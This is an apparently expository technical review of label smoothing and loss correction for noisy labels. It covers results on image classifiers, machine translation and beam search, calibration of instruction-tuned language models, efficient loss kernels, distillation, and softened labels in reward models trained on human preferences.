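Smoothing raised accuracy by three to four points, while backward correction lowered it in every case. Smoothing helped less on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6% at the best smoothing rate, while forward correction reached 73.4%.

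On CIFAR, all the methods worked better with an α far above the true noise rate, and at high values of α the corrections generally overtook smoothing. If the gains came only from matching the noise, accuracy should peak near the true rate, so part of the gain must come from something else, even for the corrections.

The training images show what smoothing changed. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues looked at the images whose labels they had corrupted:

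| Smoothing rate α | Network predicts the true class | Network predicts the wrong label it was given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 53.0% | 8.3% |

With smoothing, the network memorised fewer than half as many wrong labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3% at α = 0.2. Smoothing reduces the benefit of fitting any label very confidently. Fitting a mislabelled image means overriding what the network has learned from many similar images, so smoothing probably affects the fitting of wrong labels most.

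Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit to shrinkage of the weights. For a linear model with squared error and centred data, smoothing multiplies the best weights by 1 − α. They also prove that, in a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the term that smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all weights are zero. In their example, they fit a logistic regression to two clusters of points. Flipping 5% of the labels in one cluster moved the boundary towards that cluster. Smoothing moved it back, as did an ordinary penalty on the squared weights.

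The explanation is incomplete. In the squared-error case, all the scores shrink by the same factor, which leaves the predicted class unchanged and so can't improve accuracy. The theorem covers only the smoothing term and only linear models, and Lukasik and colleagues leave the formal link between smoothing and shrinkage open. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) also observes that there is little theory on why smoothing can do better than loss correction. Still, a plain weight penalty had a similar effect, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a model of the noise.

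The corrections also made the networks more confident, in wrong labels as well as right ones. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 11.1% with hard targets and 10.8% with smoothing at α = 0.1, but 15.3% with forward correction and 21.4% with backward correction. At α = 0.2, smoothing also did worse than hard targets, with an error of 15.6%.

Label noise also changes the results on distillation. On clean data, a smoothed teacher was usually worse than a hard-target one at a temperature of 2. Lukasik and colleagues found the reverse at the same temperature on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, where a ResNet-56 student reached 65.6% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 64.3% with an ordinary one. With a teacher trained using forward correction, the student reached 66.4%. They report far larger gains on CIFAR-10, but their accuracies for ordinary distillation there are identical to those of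 the networks trained without distillation, so the comparison is doubtful.

### Negative smoothing rates

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, treat smoothing and backward correction as one method with a single setting, α, which they allow to be negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which still sums to 1. The network's predictions remain ordinary probabilities.

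Suppose α* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels. In the two-class case, noise multiplies the difference between the two target probabilities by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − α. To recover the target that was best for clean data, the two factors together must equal 1 − α*, so

α = (α* − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If α* is 0.1, the best smoothing rate falls to zero at a flip rate of 5% and to −0.5 at a flip rate of 20%. Up to 5%, the noise only replaces smoothing that would have been useful anyway, but above that, it makes the labels too soft. If α* is zero, the formula gives exactly the backward correction. When the two flip rates differ, no single α is enough, and the model becomes overconfident about the class with fewer flipped labels.

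*An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) had also derived an optimal rate under label noise, but left open whether smoothing helps when labels are clean. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, positive smoothing can help most when labels are clean.

Their test on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, fits the formula closely. Hard targets were best on the clean data, so α* was zero:

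| Share of labels flipped | Hard targets | Smoothing, α = 0.2 | Rate from the formula | Accuracy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 87.8% | 0 | 88.2% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 87.0% | −0.15 | 88.0% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.7% | −0.36 | 87.8% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.5% | −0.67 | 87.2% |
| 40% | 82.4% | 81.0% | −1.14 | 86.4% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the predicted rate recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, while positive smoothing reduced it further. The results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise are less tidy:

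| Smoothing rate α | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88.9% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| 0.4 | 87.1% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| 0 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 75.3% |
| −1 | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.2% |
| −6 | 88.9% | 84.5% | 77.4% |

At 20% noise, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both beat hard targets by almost four points. The formula allows only one best rate, so it can't explain both gains. Positive smoothing probably helps here by reducing memorisation, as it did in Lukasik and colleagues' tests. Negative smoothing became clearly better as the noise increased, which agrees with the theory, but the best rate tested was −6 at every noise level, far below the predicted −0.3 to −2. Wei and colleagues trained the smoothed networks on two schedules and reported the better result, which may overstate the networks' lead over hard targets.

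The best rate of positive smoothing is also hard to predict. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tried rates from 0 to 0.2 on a language model trained with noisy labels to judge how difficult sentences are. A rate of 0.1 worked best, and rates of 0.15 or more made predictions worse, whereas the image networks of Lukasik and colleagues kept improving at rates well above that.

### How the corrections fail

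A negative smoothing rate leaves the loss with no lower bound, which can ruin training. Wei and colleagues measured the average loss on a small two-class dataset with 10% of the labels flipped. At −0.25, the rate given by the formula, the loss was 0.198, close to the clean value of 0.180. The loss was −28 at a rate of −0.67 and −61,893 at −1.5. At these more negative rates, the network lowers its loss more by becoming extremely confident on some examples than by getting the rest right.

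Training with ordinary cross-entropy before applying negative smoothing reduces the danger. Networks tend to learn the pattern of the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones, so negative smoothing applied later mostly strengthens correct predictions. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and α = −0.8, Wei and colleagues got 22.6% accuracy when they used negative smoothing from the beginning and 57.5% when they trained with cross-entropy first.

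Forward correction has a bounded loss, but memorisation can make it fail too. On a single example with label y, its loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce that label. Under uniform noise that class is y itself, so a network that fits every example separately ends up with the same predictions as one trained on hard targets. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) proves that, once a network has memorised its training labels, forward correction with the true matrix only assigns a fixed class to each label. The guarantee of a clean optimum applies when a network fits the average over many noisy labels of similar inputs, not when it memorises each label.

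*Label Noise* (2023) suggests setting a lower limit on the training loss. If ε = 0.2 and the true classes are certain, a network that has learned them perfectly has an average forward loss of 0.50 nats, because it can't predict which labels are flipped. Memorising the flips can lower the loss to 0.22, so a training loss below 0.50 is a sign that the network is fitting the noise.

In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, early-learning regularisation, a method designed to prevent memorisation, did much better than any form of smoothing. It reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, compared with 84.9% for negative smoothing, 83.8% for positive smoothing and 85.0% for forward correction with an estimated matrix.

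All these corrections assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In practice, people mislabel blurred pictures more often than clear ones. Suppose every picture in a group shows a cat, and 5% of the labels are wrong on the clear half and 35% on the blurred half. The average flip rate is 20%, but a correction at that rate turns the 95% of "cat" labels on clear pictures into an impossible 125%, which pushes the network towards unlimited confidence. On blurred pictures it turns 65% into 75%, when the true figure is 100%. Patrini and colleagues left this kind of noise as an open problem.

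These assumptions can limit the gains on real labels. Clothing1M contains a million pictures of clothes with noisy labels in 14 classes. Patrini and colleagues estimated its noise matrix from 50,000 pictures that also had clean labels, yet forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Wei and colleagues report 73.4% for the best positive smoothing rate and 74.2% for the best negative one, a far smaller difference than with heavy artificial noise. Accuracy rose most, to 80.4%, when Patrini and colleagues fine-tuned their forward-corrected network on the 50,000 clean labels.

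## Label smoothing in language models

A language model solves a classification problem at every position in a text. Each token in its vocabulary is a class, and the token that comes next is the label. A document of 500 tokens therefore supplies about 500 labelled examples. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) describes the standard pretraining loss as cross-entropy with a one-hot target.

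An unfinished sentence often has several reasonable next words, whereas a picture of a cat usually has one right label. *Towards a Better Understanding of Label Smoothing in Neural Machine Translation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the German "Danke", which one training pair translates as "Thank you." and another as "Thank you very much." After "Thank you", the label is a full stop in the first pair and "very" in the second, and both are correct. If the two pairs are equally common, the best prediction is 50% for each, even though both targets are hard. With enough text, hard targets therefore teach a model to spread probability over several next words where more than one is reasonable.

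Uniform smoothing gives every token other than the label the same target, whether it is a sensible alternative or a fragment of an unrelated word. The targets therefore do not reflect which other tokens could plausibly come next. At α = 0.1 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of these targets is about 0.000003.

### Better translations with worse likelihood

Label smoothing entered language modelling through machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, used α = 0.1. These are its results for English-to-German translation on development data:

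| Smoothing rate α | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

The paper's only comment is that smoothing makes the model less sure, which hurts perplexity but improves accuracy and BLEU.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average hard-target loss per token. If smoothing had only multiplied the probability of every correct token by 0.9, perplexity would have risen by 11%, to 5.19. It rose by only 5%, so something offset about half of the expected increase. The smoothed model may have made better predictions, and it may also have had a lower loss on very surprising tokens, because smoothing raises the smallest probabilities.

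BLEU depends on which words the model outputs, not on the probabilities it assigns them. Suppose the right next word is "house". One model gives "house" 45% and "home" 50%, while another gives them 43% and 40%. The second model has the worse likelihood but outputs the right word.

This also explains why translation tolerates heavy smoothing. Gao and colleagues varied α for Spanish-to-English and Dutch-to-English translation. BLEU had already risen at α = 0.1, stayed level between 0.3 and 0.6, and collapsed only as α approached 1. Their vocabulary had roughly 10,000 tokens, so even at α = 0.9 the labelled token's target is about 1,100 times any other token's.

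They also tested whether the choice of tokens to smooth matters. For German-to-English translation, they took the softened part of the target from a helper language model and applied it either at random positions or where the helper was most uncertain. Neither choice was consistently better, and performance rose with the share of tokens smoothed. If smoothing helped by expressing real doubt about particular labels, choosing the uncertain positions should have worked better. The test is not decisive, because the helper was trained only on the English sentences and so was a poor measure of uncertainty in the translation.

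Better calibration is another possible explanation for the gain in BLEU. Müller and colleagues measured the calibration of a Transformer's next-token predictions, always giving it the correct preceding words. Its ECE was 5.6% with hard targets and 1.9% with smoothing at α = 0.1. Temperature scaling with T = 1.13 lowered the hard-target model's ECE to 1.8%.

Müller and colleagues conclude that calibration explains only part of the improvement in BLEU. Calibrating the hard-target model with temperature scaling raised its BLEU score slightly, but no temperature brought it up to the smoothed model's score, even though the hard-target model had the better likelihood at every temperature. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from better word choices, as in the example of "house" and "home".

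### The length bias in beam search

Translation systems usually choose their output by beam search. At each step, the program extends each of its K partial translations by one token and keeps the K most probable results. It scores a translation by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small errors in probability accumulate.

*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that label smoothing biases beam search toward shorter translations. A model that fits its smoothed targets gives a plausible token about 1 − α times its true probability, so each token adds about log(1 − α) to the beam search score, or −0.105 at α = 0.1. A 20-token translation has ten more of these penalties than a 10-token one, which reduces its probability relative to the shorter translation to about a third of what it would be without smoothing (0.9¹⁰ ≈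 0.35).

In the extreme case, the most probable translation is an empty one. Smoothing gives the end-of-text token a probability of at least α/V at the first step, where V is the vocabulary size. With α = 0.1 and V = 32,000, that is about 0.000003. A translation of T tokens can have a probability of at most about 0.9^T, which falls below 0.000003 once T exceeds 120. A perfectly fitted model with an unlimited beam would therefore never output a translation longer than that, however long the source.

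The smoothed optimum is a known mixture, so one can undo it after training:

q = (p − α/V) / (1 − α)

Here p is the model's output and q the estimate of the true probability. In practice, Liang and colleagues subtract a constant δ from every probability, set negative results to zero, and rescale. In theory, δ should be α/V. They trained models for four language pairs, three of which appear below with their BLEU scores:

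| From English to | Beam size | Hard targets | Smoothed | Smoothed, δ = α/V | Smoothed, δ = 100/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| German | 200 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| French | 200 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 4 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Chinese | 200 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

With the usual beam of 4, the bias hardly matters. With a beam of 200, smoothing lowered scores by about a point in German and Chinese, and the theoretical correction recovered most of the loss in German but little of it in Chinese. The models trained on hard targets also got worse with the wide beam, so smoothing is only one cause of the problem. A δ a thousand times larger than the theoretical value usually worked better, probably because it discards unlikely tokens whatever their source. The experiments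 left out length normalisation, a common adjustment that favours longer outputs, so the bias should be smaller in systems that use it.

The smoothed models were badly underconfident about whole translations. For German, the reference translation was among the model's 200 best candidates for 13.6% of sentences. The smoothed model gave those candidates a total probability of 3.1%, compared with 9.7% for the hard-target model.

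Liang and colleagues note that this contradicts Müller and colleagues' result, but the two groups measured different things. Lowering confidence can correct the average error on single tokens while leaving the model underconfident on easy ones, and those errors multiply across the sequence. If a model is right 99% of the time at each of 20 positions, the whole sequence should have a probability of about 82%. Multiplying each token's probability by 0.9 reduces that to about 10%.

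### Calibration after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers, with the loss computed only on the answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with hard targets and with α = 0.1, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. These are the results on MMLU:

| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed |
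|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 34.3% | 12.5% |
| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
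| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 35.3% | 1.6% |

Smoothing lowered the calibration error in every row and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The pattern was the same on two other tests, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions), though Gemma2-2B's calibration errors there were much smaller to begin with.

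Huang and colleagues base their explanation of why tuning harms calibration on an earlier theorem. The theorem bounds a model's calibration error on new kinds of data by a quantity that shrinks as the model's features become less dependent on one another. Fine-tuning tends to make features less diverse, and the team argues that smoothing counteracts this. They support the claim about smoothing with other theoretical results rather than measurements of the features. The claim also seems to conflict with the findings on image networks, where smoothing drew the features of each class into tighter clusters.

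### Languages absent from the tuning data

A follow-up study asked whether the benefit extends to languages that the tuning data do not cover. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned similar models on the same three datasets, which consist mainly of widely used languages. They then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. The table gives the average ECE for two of the datasets:

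| Model | Tuning data | GlobalMMLU, hard | GlobalMMLU, smoothed | MMLU-ProX, hard | MMLU-ProX, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 31.7% | 4.4% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 18.5% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 5.3% | 4.3% | 13.2% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 6.6% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 7.1% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
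| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3 | 7.3% | 3.8% | 16.3% | 14.8% |

On GlobalMMLU, the untuned models had calibration errors of only 2.3% to 5.1%, so tuning with hard targets always made calibration worse. Label smoothing prevented most of this increase in error. In Yoruba, which the tuning data do not contain, tuning raised the models' confidence without raising their accuracy. Smoothing reduced the excess confidence, even though it was applied only to labels for examples in other languages.

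Tuning harmed calibration less consistently on MMLU-ProX. The untuned Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 15.0%, which ordinary tuning reduced slightly. Smoothing still reduced the error in every case, but only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies measure ECE on multiple-choice answers, not on free text. In the multilingual study, the team scored each answer option and rescaled the scores to add up to 1, which removes most of the direct effect of smoothing. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and α = 0.1, if the correct answer is "A", the smoothed target gives "A" 90% and "B", "C" and "D" about 0.00008% each. After rescaling over the four letters, "A" has 99.9997%. A model that fitted such targets exactly would still be almost certain on such a test. The measured gains must therefore come from indirect effects of smoothing on training, such as smaller logits or less memorisation.

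A low ECE on these tests is also weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on long answers. The translation results show that a model can be well calibrated on single tokens but badly underconfident about whole sequences.

### Vocabulary and hidden size

In the 2025 study, smoothing helped smaller LLaMA3 models much less than larger ones. The models were tuned on the same data, and the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters, smaller at 3 billion and smaller still at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model with a large vocabulary can be.

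Their argument starts from the hidden size D, the number of entries in the feature vector from which the model computes its logits. If the features and the output weights have bounded size, then the list of V logits, treated as a vector, has a length of at most ρ√D, where ρ combines the two bounds. Under this limit, the most confident prediction has one high logit and V − 1 equal low ones, separated by the gap

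g = ρ √(DV / (V − 1))

which is almost exactly ρ√D. The entropy of any prediction is then at least

log(1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)) + g(V − 1)e^(−g) / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−g))

This lower bound rises with the vocabulary, because there are more low logits to share the probability, and falls quickly as the hidden size grows. The same gap gives the highest possible probability for one token, 1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)). For illustration, take ρ = 0.3:

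| Vocabulary size V | Highest probability, D = 2,048 | Highest probability, D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 96% | 99.99% |
| 128,256 | 86% | 99.94% |
| 256,000 | 75% | 99.88% |

At α = 0.1, label smoothing pulls confident predictions towards 90%. If a model's confidence can't exceed 86%, it has no confidence above 90% for smoothing to reduce. Consistent with this, smoothing changed the first-generation Gemma-2B less than LLaMA3.2-1B. Both models have a hidden size of 2,048, but Gemma's vocabulary is twice as large.

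Gemma2-2B was by far the most overconfident model in the study, despite having a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304. Huang and colleagues attribute this to logit capping, which replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c) to keep it between −c and c. They say capping lowers the entropy bound, which lets a small model become overconfident.

Capping alone should do the opposite, since it can only move a logit closer to zero. Perhaps a capped model learns larger weights to compensate, but testing this would require training the same model with and without the cap, and the study compares different models.

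The entropy bound also concerns confidence over the whole vocabulary, while multiple-choice tests usually compare only the offered answers. With ρ = 0.3 and D = 2,048, the largest logit gap is 13.6, which limits a token's probability to 86% among 128,256 tokens but allows 99.9996% among four answer letters. Smoothing did help small LLaMA models less, but the bound doesn't establish why. Those models may have been less overconfident after tuning, which would leave less for smoothing to correct.

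### The memory cost

Computing the loss over a large vocabulary also takes a lot of memory. A batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B's vocabulary produces about two billion logits, and one copy of them takes 4,000 MB at two bytes each. The standard PyTorch loss keeps several copies, and its memory use reached 28,000 MB in Huang and colleagues' test, with or without smoothing.

Newer kernels (small programs written for graphics processors) avoid storing the logits, but the most efficient one did not support smoothing. The reason lies in the formula for the loss:

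log Σ_k exp(z_k) − (1 − α) z_y − α z̄

With hard targets, α is zero, so the program needs only the labelled token's logit and one running total over the vocabulary. With smoothing, the program also needs the average logit z̄, which depends on every token.

Huang and colleagues wrote a kernel that computes the logits in small blocks in the processor's fast memory. For each block, it adds to the exponential total and to the plain sum of logits, and then discards the block. To obtain the gradients, it recomputes the blocks and subtracts each token's smoothed target from its probability. These are the figures for loss and gradients together:

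| Method | Memory, hard targets | Memory, smoothed | Time, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 105 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 MB | 16,000 MB | 62 ms |
| Liger Kernels | 5,349 MB | 5,349 MB | 155 ms |
| Cut-Cross-Entropy | 1,164 MB | not supported | n/a |
| Huang and colleagues' kernel | 1,164 MB | 1,164 MB | 73 ms |

The new kernel needs almost no memory beyond the 1,161 MB that the gradients occupy, and smoothing adds no measurable overhead. Models without logit capping also allow a simpler method, because their average logit equals the dot product of the feature vector and the average output weight vector. A program can therefore compute the average without going through the individual logits. The memory problem came from a gap in the software and was not a basic obstacle to smoothing.

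### Current training recipes

Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had yet to adopt label smoothing widely in fine-tuning. The published recipes of open models fit that description, and they suggest the same for pretraining:

- *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes pretraining with cross-entropy and a small additional term called z-loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) keeps that configuration with minor changes.
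- *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retraced the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B. It used cross-entropy with z-loss in the middle stage and plain cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens in fine-tuning.
- *Apertus* (2025), on a multilingual open model, lists its changes to an earlier recipe. The one change to the loss is the Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens to reduce memorisation.
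- *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) follows the small public recipe nanochat, with next-token cross-entropy and soft clipping of the logits. The smoothing in its title applies to the network's internal features, not to labels.

Z-loss and clipping also restrain the logits, but they are poor substitutes for label smoothing. Z-loss penalises the square of log Σ exp(z_k). A model can bring this term to zero by subtracting the same number from all its logits, which leaves every probability unchanged. Z-loss therefore keeps the logits in a manageable range without limiting confidence. Clipping does limit confidence, but often only loosely. Clipping logits to ±30, for example, allows a gap of 60 between two logits, when a gap of about 16 is enough for 99% confidence in a vocabulary of 128,256.

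These recipes omit smoothing without explanation, but there are plausible reasons. A model trained on most of its pretraining text only once has little chance to memorise individual labels, and it already learns from varied text to spread probability across possible next tokens. Smoothing would also worsen perplexity, which developers use to track training.

Another likely reason is that chatbots usually sample words from the model's probabilities, whereas translation systems search for the best output. A model that fitted its smoothed targets exactly at α = 0.1 would draw one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary, so a 100-token answer would almost certainly contain nonsense. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling avoids this, but a model trained on hard targets needs this step less.

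### Soft targets from a teacher

Some language models are pretrained on soft targets, through distillation from another language model. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training its smaller models to match a large model's probabilities for the next token. These targets spread probability over plausible continuations, which differ from one context to the next.

Lu and Liu tested how good the teacher has to be. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, mixing the hard-target loss with a distillation loss, and used 24 teachers. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of data from a different random start, improved perplexity by 1.0% on text similar to the training data and by 3.5% on other kinds of text. Uniform smoothing typically makes perplexity worse, so this gain probably comes from information in the teacher's probabilities and not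 just from lower confidence.

Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average accuracy on other tasks by 1.3%, although perplexity on similar text got 1.2% worse. Weak teachers helped only when their share of the loss was small. The strongest teachers did not help the most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised accuracy by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%.

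Storing a teacher's full output is impractical on a large scale. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two bytes per probability, the targets for a trillion tokens of text would fill about 257 million gigabytes. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to keep only the most probable tokens, or a random sample drawn from the teacher's distribution, and rescale their probabilities. Keeping only the top tokens sets the targets for all the others to zero, whereas label smoothing raises them.

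In fine-tuning, a model can serve as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) give one copy of the model both the question and the reference answer. They then train a second copy, which is given only the question, to match the first copy's probabilities at each token of that answer. Because the first copy has the answer in its input, it favours the right token but still gives some probability to other wordings. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised average accuracy on a tool-use task and three sets of science questions from 71.9% to 73.6% for Qwen3-4B, and from 70.5% to 71.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues attribute these gains to keeping some probability on plausible alternatives, not to simple label smoothing.

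## Softened labels in reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices, so its training has to allow for their mistakes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked raters to compare one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and trained networks to predict the choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater comparing two clips whose rewards differ by 10 would choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real raters make some mistakes however large the difference is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

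If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the rater prefers the first clip, the predicted probability becomes

0.9P + 0.05

because half of the random answers favour each clip. This is forward correction with a flip rate of 5%, since (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) gives the same expression at ε = 0.05. When the rater prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln(0.9P + 0.05). It can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, however badly the model misjudges the pair. Without the assumption, a reward gap of 10 in the wrong direction costs a loss of 10.

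Like any forward correction, the assumption makes the model more confident about pairs on which raters disagree. If raters choose one clip 77% of the time, the optimal reward gap rises from 1.21 to 1.39. If at least 95% of the labels favour one clip, which is always the case when a pair has only one label, the gap still has no finite optimum.

Raters could also call two clips equally good, which set the target to one half for each clip. Unlike uniform smoothing, this soft target comes from a judgement about the particular pair, and training on it moves the clips' predicted rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that raters could not compare.

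They report that early experiments favoured the random-answer assumption, but their published ablation tests remove only other parts of the method. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the 2017 paper does not explain the choice of 10%, and they fitted the share of random answers to data instead. They collected 1,812 preferences between short routes in a delivery game whose true rewards they knew. A formula based on the total reward along each route predicted the choices with a loss of 0.620, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. A formula based on how far each route fell short of optimal play did better, at 0.573. Allowing for random answers improved neither loss.

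However, Knox and colleagues had already removed the data of 93 of their 143 participants for failing a comprehension test or preferring a route that ran into a sheep. This probably left few careless answers. The result suggests that screening raters can make the assumption unnecessary, and that a wrong theory of what people prefer can matter more than random mistakes.

### A finite reward gap

Label smoothing leaves the prediction alone and changes the target, giving weight 1 − ε to the order the rater chose and ε to the reverse. As in any two-class problem, the best reward gap m = r_w − r_l is then finite:

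m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

At ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or 2.20.

Smoothing and the random-answer assumption can use the same flip rate, but they act on different pairs. The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the gap upwards at ε = 0.05 (the negative of the gradient):

| Reward gap m | Hard target | Random-answer assumption | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
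| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.05 |

At a gap of −6, the model assigns the label a very low probability. Under the random-answer assumption, the label then has almost no effect on training, while under smoothing it has nearly as much effect as in ordinary training. At a gap of 6, only smoothing acts to reduce the gap. Smoothing limits the model's confidence whether or not the label is right, whereas the random-answer assumption treats a label the model finds improbable as a likely mistake.

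The optimal gap applies to each compared pair and does not limit the range of scores. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. At ε = 0.1, the optimal gap for each pair is 2.20, but all three gaps cannot be 2.20 because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 1.63 for each neighbouring pair and 3.27 for A and C. If raters compare only neighbours in a ranking of ten answers, the first and last can end up 19.8 apart. Smoothing also does not limit the scores of answers outside the training data.

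Generative reward models write out which answer is better instead of giving each answer a score. *GRAM* (2025) shows that training such a model with label smoothing amounts to Bradley-Terry training with an added regularisation term. Standard smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. The paper's own variant reached 70.6% and 83.6%.

### Preference strength

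Raters often disagree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair had one right answer and all raters erred independently at the same rate, these figures would mean error rates of about 25% and 16%. But some disagreement reflects differences in taste, where neither label is a mistake.

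Wang and colleagues looked for the doubtful pairs, which an average error rate doesn't identify, by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. The data was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, they defined the preference strength as the average of r_w − r_l over the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

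In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair scored −5.86 for strength. A pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine scored 0.0027. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 against an answer that gave it.

The team then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and compared its choices with the original labels. They matched on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of the pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of the pairs with the highest strength. This rise in agreement supports the measure, although GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models. A model trained mostly on majority opinion could also mislabel a sincere minority view as an error.

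Next, they trained separate reward models on groups of pairs with similar strength. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. The remaining groups were useful, but the strongest tenth was not the best. When a model was trained on that tenth, its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose.

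For the weakest pairs, training on flipped labels worked about as well as training on normal data. Flipping random labels would not have helped, so most of these labels must have been wrong. Soft labels also reduced the harm, but probably because they were close to flipped labels. The team's later paper gives the settings as 0.05 and 0.2 for the weakest pairs and 0.8 for the strongest. These numbers must be the weight on the given order, which leaves 95% or 80% on the reverse order for the weakest pairs. Ordinary smoothing at ε = 0.1 would still train the model to prefer the wrong answer by a reward margin of 2.20.

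Soft labels had almost no effect on the ambiguous pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles. This is surprising if smoothing works by expressing doubt about labels, since doubt is most justified for these pairs. A likely reason is that nearly random labels already make the best reward gap small. If 54.4% of the labels on similar pairs point one way, the best gap is 0.18 with hard targets and 0.14 with smoothing at ε = 0.1.

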